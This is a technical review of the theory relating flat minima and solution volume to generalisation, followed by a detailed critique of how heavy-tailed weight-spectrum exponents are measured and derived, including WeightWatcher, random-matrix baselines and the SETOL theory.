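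Another definition takes the worst loss within a fixed distance of the solution. Dinh and colleagues undermine it by shrinking the first layer until the point where all its weights are zero lies within that distance. With those weights at zero, the network gives the same output for every input, so the worst loss is high however well the original network performs. The problem also arises without ReLU units. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) finds that the largest curvature at a solution of a deep linear network can be arbitrarily high if one layer's matrix is small enough.

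More generally, they point out that a theorist can describe the same family of functions with different coordinates, and that a suitable choice turns a sharp minimum into a flat one. In their view, the older arguments for flatness rely on a comparison of probability distributions that does not depend on the coordinates, whereas flatness does.

Solution volume measured by a prior is a probability, so it stays the same when the coordinates change and the prior is converted to match. The objection therefore defeats arguments from raw volume, and from flatness around a single point with unspecified coordinates, but not arguments from the total prior measure of the solutions, which already includes all the rescaled copies of each network.

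### Ways to remove scale from the calculation

Scale drops out of a volume calculation when a symmetry makes it irrelevant, when the prior fixes it, or when the theorist optimises over it. Most of the replies to Dinh and colleagues use one of these methods to define a better measure of flatness.

Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, removed the rescaling symmetry before comparing solutions. They divided each hidden unit's incoming weights by their length and multiplied its outgoing weights by that length, so that every unit's incoming weights had length 1. They also fixed the length of the last layer, which does not affect the predicted class, and matched up hidden units between networks, because their order is arbitrary. They compared solutions from ordinary SGD, from a variant that seeks flat regions, and from a starting point chosen to produce poor generalisation.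 The flatter solutions still generalised better, so the link between flatness and accuracy was not just a side effect of rescaling, at least for solutions obtained in these ways.

A prior can fix the scale by allowing only weight vectors of the same length, as in the perceptron calculation on a sphere or when every weight is +1 or −1. A Gaussian prior is less strict. Scherlis and Belrose explain that it makes every volume finite, even when some weights have no effect on the output. But the information needed to describe a region of weight space then depends on its distance from the origin as well as its volume. Doubling all the weights roughly quadruples the distance term, so scale still matters under this prior.

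Tsuzuku and colleagues optimise scale away. They start from a PAC-Bayes bound, in which random noise of variance σ² disturbs a layer's weights. Large noise raises the training loss, and small noise makes the weights costly to describe under the prior. Apart from constants, the total cost for one layer is

Hσ² + F/σ²,

where H is the sum of the curvatures for that layer's weights and F is the sum of the squared weights. The best choice is σ² = √(F/H), which gives a cost of 2√(FH). Multiplying the layer by 10 and dividing the next layer by 10 makes F 100 times larger and H 100 times smaller, so the cost stays the same. A more elaborate version, with separate noise levels for each row and column of the matrix, also allows for the rescaling of single units.

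They tested that version on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with anywhere from none to all of the labels randomised. For a large convolutional network, that version had a correlation of 0.91 with the gap between training and test accuracy, compared with 0.71 for the trace of the Hessian. Detecting random labels is a fairly easy test, because the gap ranges from small to very large, but removing the arbitrary scale clearly helped.

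Shoham and colleagues reply that Dinh's argument fails when training includes *weight decay*, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Rescaling leaves the function alone but changes the penalty. In the two-weight example, w² + a² is 2 for the balanced solution and 100.01 for the other, so weight decay favours the balanced one. They propose to measure flatness by adding up

k / (k + κ)

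over all curvatures k, where κ is the strength of the weight decay. A direction counts as nearly 1 if its curvature is far above κ and as nearly 0 if it is far below. With κ = 0.1, the first two basins in the earlier table score 3.64 and 2.47, so this measure agrees with volume about which is flatter. Under conditions that include well-calibrated predictions, the score divided by the number of examples gives the expected gap between test and training loss in the limit of many examples. Scale still matters here, but only relative to κ.

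Another approach is to measure distance between weight settings differently. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) describes a measure by Jang and colleagues based on the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in the weights alters the predicted probabilities. Shoham and colleagues note that any explicit definition of distance makes curvature independent of the coordinates. The choice of definition can even reverse the conclusion. If the goal were to estimate the weights themselves, a sharp minimum would be better, because a steep loss determines the weights more precisely.

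A theory can remove the arbitrary scale and still explain generalisation by size rather than shape. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, treats all equivalent weight settings as a single point and defines flatness as the sum of the curvatures there, which is the scale term from the basin formula. He proves that if SGD with batch size B and learning rate η is stable near a perfect fit, in the sense that small disturbances do not grow on average, this sum is at most 2B/η. In a test on a network with ten hidden units, all 11 stable combinations of batch size and learning rate obeyed the bound. With further assumptions about the network and the data, a small sum implies that the output changes slowly with the input, which limits the error on new examples. Tsuzuku's basic measure, 2√(FH), combines two sums and likewise contains no information about how unequal the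 curvatures are.

### Where the scale of the weights affects the error

In other problems scale matters. A margin, for instance, means little without the size of the weights, and Bartlett's bound uses both. Suppose a perceptron must give every training example a raw output of size at least 1 with the correct sign. The distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example is then at least 1 divided by the length of the weight vector, and the shortest vector that does this has the widest margin.

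Risau-Gusman and Gordon, in *Statistical Mechanics of Soft Margin Classifiers*, analyse a perceptron that tolerates some violations of the margin requirement. The learner minimises half the squared length of the weights plus a constant C times the total penalty for violations, so the calculation must now solve for the length too. When the perceptron can represent the rule and C stays fixed, the error falls only as r to the power −2/3, where r is the load, instead of as 1/r. When they tune C, the classifier has a lower error than the one with the widest strict margin and comes very close to the Bayes-optimal error. The trained perceptron's outputs still depend only on the direction of its weights, but the trade-off between length and violations helps determine that direction. Statistical mechanics therefore does not generally favour shape over scale, since here it predicts how a penalty on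 scale changes the error.

In regression the output is a number, so doubling a linear model's weights doubles its predictions. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, prove that weight decay of the right strength reduces the effect of noisy training targets in a linear network. For example, suppose the true weight is 1 and noise makes the learned weight vary around it with a variance of 0.25, so the expected squared error is also 0.25. Changing only the scale, by multiplying the learned weight by 0.8, introduces a squared bias of 0.04 but reduces the variance to 0.16, so the expected error falls to 0.20.

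Scale also matters for classifiers that output probabilities. With a raw output of 2, a standard two-class model gives its predicted class a probability of 88 per cent. Tripling the output raises this to 99.8 per cent. The predicted class stays the same, but the log-loss if it is wrong rises from 2.1 to 6.0. Networks are usually trained on this loss, and its Gibbs distribution therefore depends on the scale of the output.

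### From curvatures to a weight spectrum

The shape term in the basin formula describes the curvatures of the loss, so the argument so far does not concern the spectrum of a weight matrix. The curvatures depend on the data and on all the layers together. A layer also has as many curvatures as weights, which is usually far more than the number of eigenvalues in its spectrum.

The two lists are closely related in one simple case, a two-layer network without ReLU units, with squared loss, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a fixed second layer. A change in the first layer affects the output in proportion to how much the second layer stretches it, so the curvatures for the first layer are the eigenvalues of the second layer's WᵀW, each repeated once per input.

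Even in this case, a heavier tail can make the volume larger or smaller, depending on how one fixes the scale. Suppose that 100 curvatures follow a power law with tail exponent α. Reducing α from 3 to 2.5 makes the basin's volume about 150,000 times larger if the average curvature stays the same. If the smallest curvature stays the same instead, the volume becomes about 4,200 times smaller, because the heavier tail raises the curvatures overall.

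Martin and Mahoney therefore need an extra premise to get from volume to the spectral measures. They must assume that the solution volume relevant to a trained network depends on each weight matrix mainly through the shape of its spectrum, and that heavier tails go with larger volumes, down to an α of about 2. They must also specify which of the equivalent weight settings the premise applies to, such as those that a standard training method produces, because rescaling single units can change the spectrum without changing the function. Neither Gardner's calculation nor the perceptron learning curves provide this premise, and the later attempt to derive it starts by defining a free energy for the weight matrices themselves.

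## How is the shape of a trained network's weight spectrum measured?

Anyone with a network's weights can measure the shape of its spectra, whatever the connection with solution volume turns out to be. Martin publishes a free program, WeightWatcher, that does this without training or test data. The method compares the spectra with those of random matrices and fits a curve to them, and choices in both steps can change the answer.

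### From a weight matrix to a tail exponent

The weights of one layer form a matrix W with N rows and M columns, transposed if necessary so that N is at least M. (A convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter across an image, has one such matrix for each position in the filter.) The weight spectrum is a histogram of the M eigenvalues of WᵀW. Researchers often divide WᵀW by N first, which changes the spectrum's scale but not its shape.

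An untrained layer provides the baseline. Suppose the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out in 1967 what the histogram then looks like for a large matrix. With Q = N/M for the matrix's proportions, and after the division by N, their curve is

density = Q √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πσ²λ),

and it has sharp edges at

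λ± = σ²(1 ± 1/√Q)².

With σ = 1, a square matrix has eigenvalues between 0 and 4, and a matrix four times as long as it is wide has them between 0.25 and 2.25. In a 2,000 × 500 matrix, the largest eigenvalue typically differs from the upper edge of 2.25 by only about 0.01. An eigenvalue far above the edge is therefore good evidence that the weights are not just independent noise of this kind.

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared this curve with the spectra of many trained networks. In LeNet5, a 1998 design for reading handwritten digits, the curve fitted nearly all of one layer's 500 eigenvalues, up to an edge near 3.5, and a few outliers lay between 5 and 25. In AlexNet, an image network from 2012, the curve fitted badly whatever variance they chose, because the spectrum had no visible edge and thinned out gradually up to about 30.

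The tail exponent α describes this gradual thinning. Above some cut-off λ_min, the program fits a density proportional to λ^(−α) by maximum likelihood, meaning that it picks the α that makes the observed eigenvalues most probable. For n eigenvalues above the cut-off, the answer is

α = 1 + n / [sum of ln(λ/λ_min)].

Suppose the eigenvalues above a cut-off of 1 are 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 6. Their logarithms add up to 4.17, so α = 1 + 5/4.17, or about 2.2. (In the formula as Mason-Williams and colleagues print it, the leading 1 is missing. That version gives the exponent for the share of eigenvalues above a given size, which is 1.2 here.)

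To choose the cut-off, the program fits α for each candidate and computes the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance*, the largest gap between the actual share of tail eigenvalues below some value and the share the fitted curve predicts. It then picks the candidate with the smallest distance. In the example, a cut-off of 1 gives a KS distance of 0.20, because the largest gap is just below 1.2, where the predicted share is 20 per cent and the actual share is zero. A cut-off of 1.5 leaves only 2, 3 and 6, and gives an α of 2.27 and a larger KS distance of 0.31, so the program keeps the cut-off at 1.

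Multiplying every eigenvalue by ten raises the largest from 6 to 60 and moves the best cut-off to 10, but all the ratios stay the same, so α is still 2.2.

The final step is to average α over the layers. For the contest networks, Martin and Mahoney left out layers with an α of 8 or more, because they took such a value to mean a bad fit or a nearly random matrix. Under this rule, a network's average can improve when one of its layers gets worse. For example, three layers with exponents of 3, 3 and 7.9 average 4.6. If the third exponent rises to 8.1, that layer is left out and the average falls to 3.

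### The other spectral measures

The table shows how each measure changes when the same five eigenvalues, taken as a layer's whole spectrum, are all multiplied by ten.

| Measure | Definition | Value | After multiplying by 10 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent α | Fitted power of the tail | 2.2 | 2.2 | Shape |
| Fit quality | KS distance of that fit | 0.20 | 0.20 | Shape |
| Stable rank | Sum ÷ largest | 2.28 | 2.28 | Shape |
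| Matrix entropy | Evenness of the eigenvalues (1 if all are equal) | 0.89 | 0.89 | Shape |
| Log spectral norm | log₁₀ of the largest | 0.78 | 1.78 | Scale |
| Log Frobenius norm | log₁₀ of the sum | 1.14 | 2.14 | Scale |
| AlphaHat | α × log₁₀ of the largest | 1.71 | 3.91 | Both |
| Log α-norm | log₁₀ of the sum of λ^α | 1.85 | 4.05 | Both |

AlphaHat is close to the log α-norm because the largest eigenvalue dominates a sum of high powers.

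Two further shape measures compare the layer's spectrum with that of a random matrix. The *MP soft rank* is the upper edge of the fitted Marchenko–Pastur curve divided by the largest eigenvalue. It is about 1 for a random matrix and falls towards zero as the tail grows. The *distance from a randomised copy* compares the layer's spectrum with the spectrum of the same weights in shuffled positions. Shuffling doesn't change the sum of the squared weights, so both spectra have the same total and can differ only in shape.

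Rescaling the eigenvalues can reverse the order in which AlphaHat ranks layers. If two layers each have a largest eigenvalue of 10, and their αs are 2 and 4, their AlphaHats are also 2 and 4. If all the eigenvalues are 100 times smaller, the largest is 0.1, its logarithm is −1, and the AlphaHats become −2 and −4, which reverses the ranking. Dividing WᵀW by N can therefore change the ranking. Martin and Mahoney include this division in the main text of the contest paper but omit it in the appendix.

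### The phases of training

Heavy-tailed self-regularisation began as a way of classifying spectra. Martin and Mahoney treat a trained weight matrix as random noise plus a learned signal, and they distinguish five phases as the signal grows, plus one failure case.

| Phase | What the spectrum looks like |
|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko–Pastur curve fits all of it |
| Bleeding-out | Some eigenvalues sit just above the upper edge |
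| Bulk+spikes | A random bulk, with a few eigenvalues far above it |
| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs and the bulk runs into a tail |
| Heavy-tailed | No edge, and a power law fits better than the random curve |
| Rank-collapse | Many eigenvalues are zero, a sign of too much regularisation |

A network can have learned something even if its weight spectrum looks random. For example, the squared entries of a 2,000 × 500 matrix of noise with variance 1 add up to about a million. If a rank-one signal, whose rows are all multiples of the same list of numbers, is added to this matrix, an eigenvalue separates from the bulk only if the signal's squared entries add up to more than √(NM), which is 1,000 here, or 0.1 per cent of the noise. A weaker signal can't be detected from the spectrum. At four times the threshold, the largest eigenvalue is about 3.4, clearly above the bulk's edge at 2.25.

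In the bulk+spikes phase, a size threshold can separate signal from noise. The heavy-tailed phase has no such threshold because the learned correlations come in all sizes. Martin and Mahoney found the bulk+spikes pattern in small or old networks and the heavy-tailed pattern in nearly every large modern network they examined.

They also moved a single small image network through the phases by changing only the batch size, the number of examples SGD uses for each step. One layer's spectrum was random-like at batch sizes of 250 and above, bleeding out at 100 and bulk+spikes at 32. It decayed further at smaller sizes and was close to heavy-tailed at 2. Test accuracy mostly rose as the batch size fell. But they kept the learning rate fixed, and training accuracy was also lower at batch sizes above about 100, so the networks with random-like spectra may have learned less. Training ten times longer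 gave much the same results, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a fixed learning rate may suit some batch sizes better than others.

Assigning a phase involves some judgement. For a layer of this network, nine eigenvalues lie outside the bulk if the edge is placed to match the bulk's visible end, and 18 if it is placed to match the bulk's shape just below the edge. Martin and Mahoney prefer the second fit, but they say that the difference is hard to see in a single training run and that how best to automate the choice is an open problem.

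In their survey of pretrained image and language networks, more than 80 per cent of the layers had an α between 2 and 4, and nearly all the rest were below 6. The range from 2 to 6 has since become the usual sign of a well-trained layer. On this reading, a value above 6 means that the layer has learned too little, and a value below 2 means that it has overfitted or memorised its data. A theoretical argument for treating 2 as special came later. Three layers in the survey, all from VGG image networks, had values between 1.95 and 1.98, close enough to 2 that fitting error may explain why they fell below it.

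Mason-Williams and colleagues generated 10,000 untrained layers of 512 × 512 weights, and a small but non-negligible share of them had an α between 2 and 6 by chance. A value in that range therefore does not prove that a layer has learned anything.

### Many small correlations or one huge weight

A large eigenvalue can have two very different causes. Take a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of random entries with variance 1, so that the upper edge is at 4, and change it in one of two ways:

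- Replace a single entry with 100.
- Add 0.1 to half of the entries and subtract 0.1 from the other half, in a regular pattern where each row's signs are either the same as the first row's or exactly opposite.

Either change produces an eigenvalue of about 12. The first change is in a single weight, while the second moves a million weights by a tenth of their typical size, too little for any one of them to stand out.

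Shuffling the entries distinguishes the two cases. It destroys the regular pattern in the second matrix, which then looks random again. The first matrix keeps its outlier because shuffling only moves the entry of 100.

The same problem affects whole tails. If a very large matrix has independent entries drawn from a distribution whose density falls as x^(−1−μ), with μ below 4, its spectrum has a tail exponent of 1 + μ/2. The entries of such a matrix are uncorrelated, yet Martin and Mahoney found that for μ = 2.5 its spectrum resembled that of AlexNet's last layer. They use these matrices only as a model of strong correlations and caution that a heavy-tailed spectrum need not mean heavy-tailed entries. So α alone cannot be used to determine whether a layer has strong correlations or heavy-tailed entries.

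WeightWatcher includes the shuffling test, which shuffles a weight matrix's entries, fits the Marchenko–Pastur curve to the resulting spectrum and looks for eigenvalues well beyond the curve's upper edge. Martin and Hinrichs call these eigenvalues *correlation traps* and list them among the signs of non-ideal learning. The name is confusing, because they remain after shuffling has destroyed any correlation that depends on the weights' positions. A huge entry can cause a trap, and so can a small constant added to every weight, since shuffling removes neither.

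*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) applies the test with an allowance for random fluctuations at the edge. It does not establish what causes a given trap, but reports that some traps are harmful and others benign. According to *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), the fit of α, the main measurement, may be poorer when traps are present. An α below 2 is a separate warning sign from a trap, since, as *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) points out, a smooth heavy tail can have an α below 2 without any trap.

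### Too few eigenvalues

A layer with a million weights may have only 1,000 eigenvalues, and only those above the cut-off are used to estimate α. For n independent values, the standard error of α is about (α − 1)/√n, so the five eigenvalues in the worked example give α = 2.2 ± 0.5. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, who devised the fitting method, suggest using at least 50 values. With 50 values and an α of 3, the standard error is still about 0.3.

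α is often hardest to estimate for the last layer of a classifier, because that layer has only as many eigenvalues as there are classes. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 small networks to recognise the ten digits. The last layer of each network had ten eigenvalues, and its average α was 3.8 with a standard error of 0.8. For the other layers, with 512 eigenvalues each, the standard error was at most 0.04.

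The method also works less well for larger exponents. In tests on artificial matrices, Martin and Mahoney found it reasonably reliable only for α between about 1.5 and 3.5, which excludes much of the "good" range from 2 to 6.

A power-law fit also depends on the length of the tail. In the contest paper, Martin and Mahoney quote the physicist Didier Sornette's rule of thumb that a power law is meaningful if it holds over at least two to three decades (a factor of 100 to 1,000). Among n draws from a power law, the largest is typically about n^(1/(α−1)) times the cut-off. A hundred tail eigenvalues therefore cover two decades when α is 2, but ten thousand are needed when α is 3, and the largest layers of AlexNet have only 4,096 eigenvalues in total. Some of the contest networks had tails so short that the KS distance had no clear minimum, and many different cut-offs gave equally poor fits.

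### The proportions of the matrix

The edges of the Marchenko–Pastur curve depend on Q, so even untrained layers have differently shaped spectra if their proportions differ. The largest eigenvalue is about seven times the smallest in a random 512 × 100 matrix, but the ratio is far larger in a square matrix, where the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero. A smaller ratio makes the logarithms in the formula for α smaller and α itself larger, so an elongated layer can look badly trained because of its proportions alone.

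Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, showed that a weight matrix's proportions can bias the fitted exponent α. They tested untrained networks, where every layer should have about the same α. The usual method gave some layers a much higher α than others, and the last layer's α rose as they widened the network. Their correction cuts each matrix into overlapping pieces with the same proportions, pools the pieces' eigenvalues and fits α to them. This gave the untrained layers nearly identical exponents.

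Hu and colleagues also tested the correction on a method that uses α to decide how many weights to delete from each layer of a language model. After deleting 80 per cent of the weights of LLaMA-7B, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The correction reduced perplexity from 96 to 79 with pieces of 2,000 × 2,000 weights. With pieces of 500 × 500, perplexity was between 88 and 99 depending on how many pieces they took, so the worst result was slightly worse than without the correction.

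Cutting up the matrix can also hide part of the signal. In the earlier example, the regular pattern of ±0.1 gave the full matrix an eigenvalue of 12. In a 100 × 100 piece, the same pattern is just at the threshold for leaving the bulk, so it no longer produces a separate eigenvalue. The corrected α makes layers of different proportions comparable, but it measures correlations within the pieces, which may be weaker than those across the whole layer.

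### Is the tail a power law at all?

One can fit a power law to any list of positive numbers, so obtaining a value of α is not evidence that the tail follows a power law. Martin and Mahoney compared the power law with some alternatives. In the 32 image-network layers they list, a pure power law fitted best in 22, and a truncated power law, which falls off faster at the far end, fitted best in the other ten. Neither an exponential nor a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithm follows the bell curve) fitted best in any of them.

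Mason-Williams and colleagues found much less support for a power law. They pooled the eigenvalues of their 100 networks trained on digits, which gave 51,200 values for each of the first five layers. In every layer, a log-normal, a truncated power law and a stretched exponential all fitted significantly better than a pure power law. A sample this large can reveal even small departures from a power law, and pooling 100 slightly different spectra may create some of its own.

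They also tested individual layers in five large pretrained models: two image networks, two versions of GPT-2, and Pythia-1B. The combined results for 345 layers are as follows.

| Alternative | Power law significantly better | Alternative significantly better | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 34 | 9 | 302 |
| Log-normal | 0 | 20 | 325 |
| Truncated power law | 0 | 50 | 295 |
| Stretched exponential | 3 | 23 | 319 |

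The zero for the truncated power law means little, because that distribution includes the pure power law as a special case and so can never fit worse. The zero for the log-normal is stronger evidence. But by far the most common result is that a single layer has too few eigenvalues to show which distribution fits better. Martin and Mahoney's 32 layers were fully connected, mostly with 1,000 to 4,096 eigenvalues, so the two studies may disagree partly because they tested different kinds of layer.

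α can still describe a tail that does not follow a power law. By its formula, α − 1 is the reciprocal of the average logarithm of the ratio of each tail eigenvalue to the cut-off, which is a sensible description of any tail. But α then depends on the cut-off, whereas a true power law has the same exponent wherever the tail begins. In a log-normal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, for example, the local exponent is 2 where the logarithm is one standard deviation above its mean and 3 where it is two above. Two layers with the same kind of spectrum could therefore get different values of α only because the program started their tails in different places.

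## Can spectral-shape measures be derived from solution volumes?

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 propose parts of the missing connection between solution volume and the shape of a weight spectrum. Martin is an author of the first and Mahoney of the other two.

### The trained layer as teacher

In the perceptron calculation, the teacher was the true rule and the student was the learner. In SETOL, Martin and Hinrichs make the trained layer the teacher, taking its weight matrix W directly from the network's file. The students are random matrices S with a similar spectrum.

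The overlap between two perceptrons with weight vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and a linear student's error is 1 minus that overlap. For matrices with N rows, Martin and Hinrichs replace the cosine with the matrix SᵀW/N, where S is the student and W is the teacher, which is the trained layer. They average the sum of this matrix's squared entries over students from a Gibbs distribution that favours agreement with the teacher. They call the square root of this average the *layer quality*, and estimate the network's accuracy by multiplying the qualities of all its layers. They derive the averages from a free energy, which is low when a large volume of students agrees with the teacher.

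Agreement with a trained layer is different from accuracy. If the network has learned a wrong rule, a student that copies it perfectly has the highest possible overlap and makes all the same mistakes. The theory therefore has to assume that a layer which similar random students tend to match is also a layer that generalises. It makes several other assumptions:

- The inputs are independent random numbers, and each layer is linear.
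- The layers are statistically independent, so a theorist can analyse each one alone.
- The temperature is high, the annealed approximation holds and the layer is very wide.
- The students' spectra have the same form as the trained layer's, including the same tail exponent α.
- Only the directions in the tail of the spectrum matter for generalisation.

### The volume-preserving condition

The squared overlap depends on a student only through its correlation matrix, SᵀS/N or the closely related SSᵀ/N. Martin and Hinrichs therefore average over correlation matrices instead of over all matrices S. This change of variables needs a correction factor because some correlation matrices correspond to many more weight matrices than others. For example, if S is a single column of 1,000 weights, increasing its norm by 10 per cent moves it to a shell with about 10⁴¹ times the volume. For wide layers,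 the correction factor is roughly the determinant of the correlation matrix (the product of its eigenvalues) to the power N/2.

To remove this factor, they first restrict the calculation to the tail, since the many tiny eigenvalues outside it would make the determinant almost zero. They then require the tail eigenvalues to satisfy

ln λ₁ + ln λ₂ + … + ln λₙ = 0,

so that their product is 1 and the correction disappears. This is the *volume-preserving condition*. The volume in its name belongs to the change of variables and is not the solution volume. They justify the condition with a saddle-point approximation, which replaces an average by its dominant term. They also assume that the correction fluctuates independently of the overlap, which they say is purely for mathematical convenience.

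The condition depends on the scale of the weights. Suppose a layer has eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1, so the tail is the whole list. If every eigenvalue is halved, the largest five already multiply to 1. If every eigenvalue is doubled instead, no tail meets the condition, because the product is still 128 when all seven are included. The tail exponent α is the same in all three cases.

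For an exact power law, the logarithms of the tail eigenvalues average to ln λ_min + 1/(α − 1), where λ_min is the start of the tail. A tail with α = 2 therefore meets the condition if it starts at 0.37, and a tail with α = 3 does if it starts at 0.61. Multiplying the weights by a suitable constant makes a tail with any exponent meet the condition, so it can single out α = 2 only if something else fixes the scale of W.

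Martin and Hinrichs divide WᵀW by N and apply a further normalisation based on the number of columns, M. They note that software testing the condition must choose the right normalisation. In a ReLU network, though, rescaling two neighbouring layers so that every output stays the same would break the condition in both layers.

### From tail eigenvalues to α

With the correction gone, a known result for integrals over random matrices gives the squared layer quality as a sum with one term for each tail eigenvalue. Each term depends on the *R-transform*, a function that encodes the spectrum's mean, variance and higher-order features. Most real spectra have no formula for their R-transform, so Martin and Hinrichs try several simple models.

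| Assumed spectrum | What determines the layer quality | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Separate spikes | Sum of the tail eigenvalues | Scale |
| Free Cauchy, for α = 2 | Largest eigenvalue | Scale |
| Lévy–Wigner, for α below 2 | (α − 1) × log of the largest eigenvalue | Both |
| Inverse Marchenko–Pastur | α × sum of the logs of λ/λ_min | Shape |

The first two models lead to scale measures. To get from a layer's largest eigenvalue to α, Martin and Hinrichs assume, "for illustrative purposes", that the eigenvalue's logarithm is proportional to 1/α. This is reasonable for layers whose tails start at the same point and contain the same number of eigenvalues. With 100 tail eigenvalues above 1, the largest is typically about 100 if α is 2 and about 10 if α is 3. But multiplying the weights of the layer with α = 3 by ten raises its largest eigenvalue to about 1,000 without changing α, so that layer then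 has the larger maximum of the two.

The last model comes closest to deriving α. The sum of ln(λ/λ_min) is the same sum that appears in the formula for fitting α, where it equals n/(α − 1) for n tail eigenvalues. If the tail starts at the fitted cut-off, the squared quality is then

n α / (2(α − 1)),

which is n at α = 2, 0.75n at α = 3 and 0.67n at α = 4. A heavier tail means higher quality, and the scale of the weights drops out. However, the number of tail eigenvalues matters at least as much as the exponent, and the quality goes on rising below α = 2, reaching 1.5n at α = 1.5. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer 2.

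Martin and Hinrichs keep only the largest term of this sum and identify the result with AlphaHat, which multiplies α by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue. The match is loose, because their expression contains the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the cut-off, whereas AlphaHat uses the eigenvalue itself and so changes with scale. A higher AlphaHat also means a better layer in the new formulas, but in earlier studies better models had lower values. Martin and Hinrichs suggest that the earlier work used eigenvalues without the normalisation, which could make the logarithms negative, but they say they have not checked this rigorously.

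### Why an exponent of 2?

Martin and Hinrichs call a layer ideal when α is about 2 and the tail both meets the volume-preserving condition and contains everything that helps the network generalise. Their reasons are mostly empirical, but they also state, incorrectly, that the variance of a power-law spectrum becomes infinite when α falls below 2. For a density proportional to λ^(−α), the variance is infinite when α is 3 or less, and the mean is infinite when α is 2 or less. If infinite variance were harmful, it would also harm layers with α between 2 and 3, which the theory counts among the best.

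The boundary at α = 2 is where the mean eigenvalue becomes infinite. For a tail that starts at 1, the mean is (α − 1)/(α − 2), which is 2 at α = 3 and 11 at α = 2.1. Apart from normalisation, the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squared weights. When α is below 2, the largest eigenvalue typically holds a share of that sum that does not shrink to zero as the layer grows, so a few directions dominate even a huge layer. This could plausibly harm generalisation, but the argument does not prove that it does. Any real layer also has a finite number of eigenvalues, so their mean and variance are always finite.

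### Tests of the theory

Martin and Hinrichs tested their conditions on a three-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. They varied the learning rate and the batch size, with five random starts for each setting. The first layer, which contains 88 per cent of the weights, behaved much as they predicted. As the learning rate increased, the layer's α fell towards 2 and the test error fell too. At the highest rate, α dropped below 2 and both training and test errors rose.

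They also compared where the tail starts under the usual power-law fit and under the volume-preserving condition. In the first layer, the gap between the two cut-offs shrank almost linearly and reached zero at about α = 2. The cut-offs would have met at a different exponent under a different normalisation, so this agreement is only as convincing as the choice of normalisation. In the second layer, α never reached 2 when both layers were trained, and at the most extreme settings the gap widened even as α fell.

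They tested whether the tail contains what the network has learned by deleting all the other components of the weight matrices. With the volume-preserving cut-off, the test error hardly changed, which supports the idea that a small part of each matrix is responsible for generalisation. But the result was the same at every learning rate and throughout training, even early on, when α was still high, so it does not show that α = 2 is special.

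Two further results count against a sharp optimum at α = 2. When Martin and Hinrichs trained only the first layer, the test error kept falling after α dropped below 2, though more slowly. They also calculated the layer quality numerically from the measured spectra. At a batch size of 1, the first layer's squared quality exceeded 100 per cent even though the network's error had risen, which should not happen if this quantity represents the layer's contribution to accuracy.

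They compared the two cut-offs again on public models. The gap between them tended to be smaller in layers with α closer to 2, both in image networks such as VGG and ResNet and in the language models Falcon and Llama. Of the four language models, only the 65-billion-parameter Llama had layers that reached both α = 2 and a gap of zero. These comparisons relate two properties of the spectrum and do not involve accuracy.

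### Where heavy tails could come from

Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, look for a mechanism that gives trained layers heavy-tailed spectra without heavy-tailed entries. Training could produce such spectra by amplifying random fluctuations from step to step, but this tends to make the entries heavy-tailed too. Correlations in the data alone do not explain the spectra either, because different architectures trained on the same data do not have similar exponents.

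Their own model splits a network into its last layer and its *features*, the numbers that the earlier layers feed into the last one. They treat training as a noisy process that trades a low loss against staying close to the initial distribution of the weights. For a given set of features, the result is a Gibbs distribution over the last layer's weights, with a weighted solution volume Z. The features are then distributed as

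(initial probability) × Z^(T₁/T₂),

where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the last layer and of the features. If the two temperatures are equal, features that give the last layer ten times the solution volume become ten times as likely. If T₁ is twice T₂, they become a hundred times as likely. This is a volume argument in the original sense, because training favours features that many different last layers could use to fit the data.

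To get from there to a spectrum, they assume a standard form for the distribution of trained feature matrices and vary how strongly the eigenvalues repel one another. A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries a and d and off-diagonal entry b illustrates the effect. The gap between its eigenvalues is

√((a − d)² + 4b²).

If all three entries are random, the gap between the eigenvalues is tiny only when a − d and b are both tiny, which is rare. Fixing the eigenvectors by setting b to zero makes close eigenvalues much more common. In a large matrix, strong repulsion holds the eigenvalues in a rigid arrangement with a sharp edge, the Marchenko–Pastur curve. If the network's structure restricts the eigenvectors, the repulsion weakens and some eigenvalues lie much further out.

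Hodgkinson and colleagues measure this with a parameter κ, the repulsion strength multiplied by the matrix size. As κ goes to infinity, the spectrum approaches the Marchenko–Pastur curve, while smaller values give heavier tails. Correlated data and lower training temperatures also contribute to heavy tails in their model.

The model's weight spectra fall off exponentially at large λ, so they are not pure power laws. The exponential is multiplied by a power of λ whose exponent is greater than −1, so no parameter of the model corresponds to an α between 2 and 6. Fitting a power law to part of such a spectrum still gives a value of α. The spectrum's mean and variance are finite whatever that value is, so α = 2 does not mark any boundary in this model.

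### A free energy from the last layer

*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct attempt to explain the spectral measures, and the same family of spectra appears in it. The paper calculates a free energy for a network's features using only the weights of the last layer.

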